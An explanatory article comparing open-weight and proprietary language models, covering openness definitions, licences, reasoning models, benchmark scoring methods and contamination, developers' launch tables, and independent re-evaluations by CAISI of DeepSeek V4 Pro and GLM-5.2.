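# Open-weight and proprietary language models compared: claims to be the best, reproducibility and visible reasoning

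## What is released, what is withheld and what a comparison tests

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models as files that anyone can download and run. Developers of proprietary models keep the files on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, tracks 96 models and classes 51% of them as open in some way.

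Developers also switch between open and closed releases. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 (2019), kept GPT-3 (2020) closed, then published gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark, which it promised to open but had not opened by September 2026. So it makes more sense to classify individual releases as open or closed than to classify companies that way.

### Weights, tokens and probabilities

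The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts until the system predicts text well. A component called the tokenizer cuts text into the tokens the model works on, which are words or pieces of words. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights), according to *Kimi K3*, the data sheet published with the model.

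Running a model means putting a sequence of tokens through a long calculation in which the weights are the constants. The result is a raw score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, which the software turns into a probability that this token comes next:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability near 1 and splits the rest among all other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for each token of the answer. The person running the model can set the temperature, $T$. When $T$ is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token. When $T$ is 1, it draws from the model's own probabilities, so it sometimes picks less likely tokens. The same question can then produce different answers on different runs, and two testers can get different scores from identical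 weights.

### What the files contain

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and enough code for users to compute the whole probability distribution for any input.

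Kimi K3 fits this description. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day the weights came out. This is roughly the expected size, since Moonshot stores each of the 2.8 trillion weights in four bits, or half a byte, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. Anyone with the considerable hardware required can fetch the files and start the model with a few lines of code.

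Such a release usually lacks the training data and the code used to train the model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, make this complaint about Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the open-weight families of Meta, Alibaba and Google. Outsiders can run these models but cannot reproduce them or inspect their training data. A fully open model also includes the data and code. Liu and colleagues name OLMo and SmolLM as examples, and their own Instella, a small model from the chip maker AMD, is another.

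| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and running code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full next-token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | The data or a recipe for it |
| Examples | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 | OLMo, SmolLM, Instella |

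A user of a proprietary model sends text in and gets text back. Michaelov and colleagues say that the system between input and output may include a hidden prompt that the provider adds before the user's question, filters, web search, a calculator, hidden reasoning and sometimes more than one language model. They call this a credit assignment problem, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of a good answer comes from the model and how much from the other components.

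When Moonshot AI ran Claude Fable 5, a proprietary model from Anthropic, on its in-house coding test, 13 of the 80 tasks triggered a fallback, in which the service passes the request to another model, and one more ended in a refusal. The score Moonshot reported for Fable 5 therefore measures the whole service, including the fallbacks and the refusal. That is arguably the right measure for a buyer, who gets the whole service, but it is a poor guide to which company trained the better model.

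Open weights solve this problem only for people who use them. Someone who tests DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own app is in the same position as someone testing ChatGPT.

### How open is open

Most of the disagreement over what "open" means is about data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must explain where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all the data that is publicly available or that others could obtain or buy, with directions for finding it.

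The developer may keep some of the data private. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says this is meant to make open-source AI possible in fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. With a detailed description, another hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Critics hold that anything short of full access to the data gives up reproducibility. The Initiative replies that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, but the critics' position is better for comparing test scores, because nobody can search a description of the data for leaked test questions.

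Even the milder rule excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla prints the ten points of the Initiative's older software definition beside this finding, but none of them concerns training data, so the finding must rest on the AI definition. Fully open models exist outside the count, which covers only releases that Mozilla considered notable. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

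DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model by the definitions above, although DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "fully open-source". The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model on January 20, 2025. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which assesses what the company discloses, gives DeepSeek zero for describing how it acquires data and zero for naming its public datasets, web crawler and licensed sources. The company has said that it trained the underlying base model on plain web pages and e-books, but that is far too little detail to rebuild the model.

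RedMonk describes two schemes that grade openness instead of classifying models as open or closed. The Model Openness Framework scores a project on 17 components across its whole development. A simpler scheme from the G7 governments has four tiers, based on weights, deployment code, training code, training data and restrictions on use.

### Licences

Restrictions on use are separate from missing parts, and R1 has about as few restrictions as a model can have. DeepSeek released R1's code and weights under the MIT License, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. It also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs, a practice known as distillation.

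Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 under its own licence, which makes a similarly broad grant but adds conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners.

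The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause therefore gives Moonshot a say over nearly every large host. Even so, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through a single marketplace on release day. He also credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

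The two licences differ very little for a researcher who wants to test the model, because a university lab does not run a $20 million hosting business. The difference matters more for who can serve the model to others. A permissive licence also does not settle the data question. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this does not mean they meet the Initiative's definition of open source AI.

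### Reasoning models

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the method most clearly for a forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave that model problems with checkable answers and automatically rewarded it for reaching the correct final answer and for placing the steps between markers that separated them from the answer. The content of the steps did not affect the reward. During training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

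In one trace in the paper, R1-Zero works on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$. It squares both sides, rearranges the result into a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the first line. R1 had further training, partly to make traces like this readable (R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese) and partly to improve it at tasks such as writing.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, according to its listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access (*DeepSeek*, 2025). The two figures differ because R1 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Users could read R1's whole reasoning trace, which not every provider allows.

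Reasoning models are harder to compare because the length of the reasoning trace is another setting that can vary. Kimi K3 has three levels of effort, "low", "high" and "max", and Moonshot AI reports all the model's scores at "max". A customer who runs the same weights at "low" can't assume they will get those scores.

### What "state of the art" means

Most claims that a model is the best are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Testers run a model on these tasks using a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, token limits and scoring code. The score depends on both the harness and the model's weights.

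A benchmark score also depends on what the model saw in training. If the training data included the test questions or their answers, a high score may reflect memory, a problem called contamination. Instella is a milder case. Its developers took the practice questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, had another model turn each into a small program, and changed the numbers to produce 28.5 million tokens of new exercises. This is legitimate because they did not use the test questions, but anyone reading Instella's GSM8K score would want to know about it. They can find out because Instella is fully open. If the developers of a proprietary or open-weight model had done the same, outsiders would have to rely on the developers' account or guess.

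The usual defence against test questions ending up in training data is a held-out benchmark, whose questions the organisers keep from the public. It works better for open-weight models, which a tester can run privately, because testing a proprietary model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

"State of the art" means almost nothing unless the speaker names the test, the settings, the rivals and the date. For example, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, its table put K3 first on BrowseComp, a test of web research, with 91.2 against 90.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote, Moonshot used a harness that condenses the accumulated text whenever it reaches 300,000 tokens. Without this condensing, and with its full window of a million tokens, K3 scores 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot copied the rivals' scores on this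 test from Anthropic and OpenAI rather than running the models itself. A fifth rival, GLM-5.2, has no score.

Moonshot's table supports a narrower claim, that in July 2026 K3 had the highest BrowseComp score of the five models listed with one, with text condensed at 300,000 tokens and effort at maximum. That is still an achievement for a model anyone can download, but the result is dated because Anthropic and Moonshot have both since released stronger models.

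The choice of rivals can affect a model's ranking as much as the settings do. Amazon launched an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and reported results on seven coding benchmarks. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜*, Ergo came first on these benchmarks among American open-weight models, and first or second among all the open-weight models that Amazon compared. Neither ranking includes a proprietary model.

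With the test named as the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and the date as December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the proprietary models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro the open-weight ones, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

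## Developers' own benchmark tables

Nearly every launch includes a table comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals. The developer reports its own model's scores and chooses the tests and the rivals. DeepSeek's table for R1 is worth studying because the company included many rows, several of which R1 lost, and explained its settings in some detail.

### DeepSeek-R1 against o1, GPT-4o and Claude

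The main table in *DeepSeek-R1* has 21 rows and compares the model with three others. The most important of these is the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model DeepSeek was trying to match. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), do not produce long reasoning traces. Bold marks the highest of the four scores in each row.

| Test | Subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
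|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.3 | 87.2 | **91.8** | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | Corrected MMLU | 88.9 | 88.0 | – | **92.9** |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder MMLU | 78.0 | 72.6 | – | **84.0** |
| DROP | Reading passages | 88.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 | **92.2** |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | **86.5** | 84.3 | – | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 65.0 | 49.9 | **75.7** | 71.5 |
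| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 28.4 | 38.2 | **47.0** | 30.1 |
| FRAMES | Long documents | 72.5 | 80.5 | – | **82.5** |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 52.0 | 51.1 | – | **87.6** |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests | 85.2 | 80.4 | – | **92.3** |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 38.9 | 32.9 | 63.4 | **65.9** |
| Codeforces, percentile | Contest programming | 20.3 | 23.6 | **96.6** | 96.3 |
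| Codeforces, rating | Contest programming | 717 | 759 | **2061** | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | **50.8** | 38.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 45.3 | 16.0 | **61.7** | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | School competition maths | 16.0 | 9.3 | 79.2 | **79.8** |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 78.3 | 74.6 | 96.4 | **97.3** |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese olympiad maths | 13.1 | 10.8 | – | **78.8** |
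| CLUEWSC | Chinese language | 85.4 | 87.9 | – | **92.8** |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 76.7 | 76.0 | – | **91.8** |
| C-SimpleQA | Facts, in Chinese | 55.4 | 58.7 | – | **63.7** |

R1 has the highest score in 13 rows, o1 in six and Claude in two. These counts leave out the paper's columns for the smaller o1-mini and for V3, DeepSeek's earlier model. With those columns included, R1 leads 12 rows, because V3 has the highest score on C-SimpleQA, at 68.0.

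DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's official reports instead of testing the model itself, because it found OpenAI's API hard to reach from mainland China. Ten rows in DeepSeek's table have no o1 score, presumably because OpenAI had not published one, and R1 has the highest score in nine of them. In the other eleven rows, R1 beats o1 in five and loses in six. Two of those six losses are for the same Codeforces contests, reported once as a percentile and once as a rating, so counting Codeforces once leaves the two models tied at five wins each.

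"R1 leads 13 of 21 tests" and "R1 and o1 are level" come from the same table. The second better describes how the two reasoning models compare, and DeepSeek also describes R1 as comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks in the paper's abstract.

The table could have had a different winner if it had included fewer benchmarks. R1 leads on all three mathematics benchmarks. o1 leads on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, which test knowledge, and scores 17 points higher than R1 on SimpleQA. Claude beats both reasoning models on SWE-bench Verified, so a company selling a coding assistant could have listed that benchmark first.

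Some of the leads are also tiny. The AIME 2024 benchmark has 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 is less than a fifth of one problem. With so few problems, a score depends heavily on which ones the competition happened to set. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from the selection of problems can be as large as $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/30}$, or about 7 points for each model.

### One model, several scores

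The three published scores for R1-Zero on AIME 2024 all come from DeepSeek. The January 2025 version of the paper gives 71.0% and the revised version 77.9%, both for single answers. Both versions also give 86.7% for majority voting.

To get the single-answer score, known as pass@1, DeepSeek had the model answer each AIME problem $k = 64$ times and took the average:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

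Here $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The average of this score over all problems estimates how often a user who asks once will get the right answer. In majority voting, a program finds the most common of the 64 answers and grades only that one. A third measure, pass@64, counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is correct.

Suppose 26 of the 64 answers to a problem are correct and the other 38 are scattered over many wrong values. Pass@1 is 0.41, but voting gives full marks. If only six answers are correct and 40 have the same wrong value, pass@1 is 0.09, voting gives zero and pass@64 still gives full marks.

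R1 scores 79.8% on single answers, 86.7% by voting and 90.0% on pass@64. The test has 30 problems, so 86.7% means 26 correct answers. R1 and R1-Zero both reach that score by voting, although R1 is 1.9 points ahead on single answers. Changing the measure can also reverse a ranking. In the January 2025 paper, the September 2024 version of o1 scored higher than R1-Zero on single answers (74.4% to 71.0%) but lower by voting (83.3% to 86.7%).

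Listing a voted score beside a rival's single-answer score is therefore misleading. Voting also makes the product much more expensive, since the user pays for 64 answers to get one. It is only straightforward where a program can tell that two answers are the same, as it can with AIME's whole numbers.

Other settings matter too:

- **Prompt.** DeepSeek found that putting worked examples before the question consistently lowered R1's scores. For MMLU-Pro, C-Eval and CLUEWSC, whose original prompts contain such examples, it rewrote the prompts without them. A tester who uses the originals should expect R1 to do worse.
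- **Temperature.** With the temperature at zero, long traces repeated themselves more and scores varied widely between saved versions of the model. DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over several answers.
- **Token limit.** DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average but more than 18,000 on the hardest problems. A limit of 16,000 would have cut R1 off on the problems that best separate strong models from weak ones.
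- **Tools.** R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but newer models can. A June 2026 table from R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, includes two Anthropic models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, Mythos 5 beats the older Mythos Preview by 59.0 to 56.8. With tools, Mythos Preview is ahead by 64.7 to 64.5.

The harness can differ between columns of the same table. For DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 in its own Kimi Code harness but took most of the rivals' scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard and GLM-5.2's from that model's release post. A footnote gives K3's leaderboard score, 67.3 with the mini-SWE-agent harness, which is the fairer number to compare with the others.

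### Contamination and fresh questions

These settings matter little if the model has already seen the questions. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review, reports that DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek took its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter.

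A filter like this misses paraphrases. The paper acknowledges this and says that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. These include MMLU, DROP, GPQA and the problems behind MATH-500. AIME 2024 may be contaminated too. The competition took place early in 2024, and the base model's training data ran to July of that year, so people had several months to post and discuss solutions online.

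Questions written after the training data ends are a better check, and the revised paper reports two such tests. On the 2024 AMC 12, another American school competition, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0. On AIME 2025, o1 solved an average of 12.0 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3. R1's 75% accuracy there is not far below its 79.8% on AIME 2024, so memorization cannot explain most of the earlier score.

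V3, which shares its base model with R1, fell from 39.2% on AIME 2024 to 22% (3.3 of 15 problems), while GPT-4o's score rose slightly. With only 15 problems, the drop could easily be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the base model had been trained on some of the 2024 solutions.

The revised paper also tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, including olympiads. R1 solved 61.8% of them and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. R1 did better in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, so its AIME score poorly predicts its results on harder competition mathematics.

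### Two launch tables from late 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 with a chart of 14 evaluations in coding, science and office work. The text of its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* opens with two coding results. The first is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark of realistic command-line tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%.

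K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, an internal Moonshot benchmark, against 55.95% for Moonshot's older K3. Outsiders cannot run this test. The result is some evidence that Moonshot's models are improving, but it doesn't show how K3.1 Pro compares with its rivals.

Further results appear in 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese article whose title says that K3.1 Pro thrashes GPT-6 Astra with one hand held back. The scores are less one-sided than that:

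- On OfficeQA Pro v2, a test on financial documents, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 64.4 to 62.2.
- On GDPval-AA, a rating based on realistic work tasks, it came third with 1,846, behind Opus 5.5 (1,866) and Meta's Muse Wonder (1,857).
- On BenchCAD, a test of 3D modelling, it was almost level with Opus 5.5 without tools, at 72.8% to 73.0%. With tools it scored 92.7%, behind both Opus 5.5 (96.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (95.9%).

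In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reads Moonshot's benchmarks as putting the model roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which seems about right.

Moonshot published these scores before it published the weights, but it was already selling access to the model, so outsiders could test it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself and got 67%, according to 字母榜, slightly more than Moonshot had reported. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore went too far in saying that nobody outside the company could check the numbers. Maier also objected that "open-weight" described only an intention at that point, and outsiders did have to wait to run the model on their own machines. The weights are now available from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models.

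Anthropic's table of November 9 covers two models, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counts fourteen benchmarks in the table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts fifteen lines of scores, because one benchmark is scored in two ways, and finds one of the two new models ahead on thirteen lines.

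That count is accurate, but it combines results from two products. Of the 13 wins, those in cybersecurity and protein design belong to Mythos, which ordinary customers cannot buy. The two losses are to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and to Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on one of the two scorings of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

Fable leads GPT-6 Astra and Carbon on two coding benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept, Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, the scores were 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%. But Fable's FrontierCode result comes from an effort setting called Xhigh, and Carbon's from Medium. Franzen also reports that Fable scored lower at Max, the most expensive setting, than at Xhigh. Anthropic's choice of Xhigh is reasonable, since customers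 can choose it too, but the table doesn't show how Carbon would do with more effort.

Several rows have no score for Carbon, possibly because Google had released it only to a limited group of users. As with o1 in DeepSeek's table, a rival with no score cannot win the row. The laboratories used different tasks for one cybersecurity benchmark, CyScenarioBench, so the gap between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber means little.

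Neither company's benchmark table is much help to a buyer choosing between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2. Moonshot published its table before Fable 5.2 existed, and the rivals that Franzen names from Anthropic's table are all proprietary. Cybersecurity scores would be especially hard to compare because, according to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A low score would partly reflect that decision.

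### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0 have replaced older coding tests, especially SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. That benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each task gives the model a real report of a software problem and the project's code. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The best score in DeepSeek's table was 50.8%, far enough below 100% that the benchmark could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

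By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It also gives contamination as a reason, since the tasks and their fixes come from public code and models have likely trained on both.

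These percentages imply a rough ceiling on scores. The audit covered about 138 tasks and found about 82 of them flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct code with no information about the tests should therefore score about 84%, or slightly more if some of its fixes happened to pass flawed tests. Yet R&D World's June 2026 table lists Fable 5 at 95.0% and Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Perhaps OpenAI's audit was too strict. If not, the models must either have memorized published fixes or be very good at guessing what the tests check for, and OpenAI did not build the benchmark to measure either ability.

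The same table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also trails on SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI recommended instead, with 58.6% against 80.0% for Fable 5, so switching tests did not spare OpenAI an unfavourable comparison.

SWE-bench Pro also soon proved flawed. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Developers need new tests partly because existing ones turn out to have such flaws, and each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

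### Why developers report their own scores

Developers have to run these tests whether or not they publish the results. OpenAI says it needs accurate measurements to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, and that it tracks progress with benchmarks at each release. Published scores give customers some evidence about a model on the day it is released, when few outsiders have had time to test it.

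Developers also know how to get the best from their own models. Someone who tested R1 with worked examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero would have understated what it can do. Companies do publish unfavorable results. DeepSeek, for example, included R1's IF-Eval score, which is the lowest in its row, even counting the two columns left out above.

Outsiders also sometimes cannot fully test a proprietary model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. They met the same refusals and fallbacks as Moonshot, with the weaker Opus 4.8 answering some prompts, so only Anthropic could say how Fable 5 itself would have scored.

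This is a good reason for Anthropic to publish its own figures, but it also means customers have to take some of them on trust. Moonshot has less excuse to ask for that trust now that anyone with enough hardware can run K3.1 Pro, with Moonshot's settings or different ones.

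## Outside evaluators who rerun the tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, regularly runs new Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and compares them with American models, most of them proprietary. It published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. Both models did worse than their developers' claims suggested, although some individual scores almost exactly matched the developers' own.

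### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all proprietary models. V4 Pro had the highest score on two contest programming tests and came within 0.2 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed all three on GPQA Diamond, by at most 4.2 points.

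CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

This contrast is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which never claimed to be only two months behind. The company wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated the lag at roughly three to six months. *DeepSeek V4*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes that estimate and adds that the gap feels larger. The disagreement is therefore over whether the lag is three to six months or eight.

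CAISI ran the weights itself, so a fault at a hosting company could not have lowered V4's scores. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for temperature, context length, answer length, system prompt and reasoning effort. To check for mistakes in its installation, it tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek had reported 90.1% and CAISI got 90%.

That match rules out the most obvious errors, such as a damaged download or a token limit that cuts off the reasoning trace. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools, so a flaw in the software that lets the model run commands and edit files would not affect the score.

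For tasks that do need tools, CAISI used a simple agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The agent is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and carries on. Each attempt has a budget of weighted tokens:

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ the number of different input tokens it reads, and $I$ the total including repeats. The weight on $I$ is small because an agent rereads its whole history at every step, which soon adds up to millions of tokens. The budget was one million weighted tokens for two of the tests and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

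The results in the table are percentages, except for the last row, which combines them into a single rating. All four models ran at their highest listed effort setting.

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
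| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Combined rating | All of the above | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

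V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was one point behind on GPQA. Opus 4.6's much higher rating comes mainly from CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it led by 14 to 17 points. DeepSeek's paper does not include any of those three tests.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also the two held-out benchmarks. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which a few outside parties may have seen. Low scores on held-out tests would be expected if V4's developers had trained it with the well-known public benchmarks in mind, or if V4 were worse at long coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

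They do make it unlikely that DeepSeek misreported anything. The only other test in both sets of results is SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI got 74%. CAISI says in a footnote that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. Opus 4.6's score dropped less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's results, but V4's score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

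The results apply only to the preview, which DeepSeek replaced in August with an official release. According to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the official release has much stronger agentic abilities.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its guide to the model files, the company calls GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It reports 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Z.ai also reported a score of 74.4% on FrontierSWE's long coding tasks, one point behind Opus 4.8. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for a similar number of tokens.

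CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the first claim but not the last. The agency judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both in coding and overall. It rated the model on par with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
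| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

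In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench and 12 on SWE-bench Verified. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also scores well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These results contradict the general claim about its coding ability, but CAISI did not run Terminal-Bench or FrontierSWE, so Z.ai's scores on those tests may be accurate.

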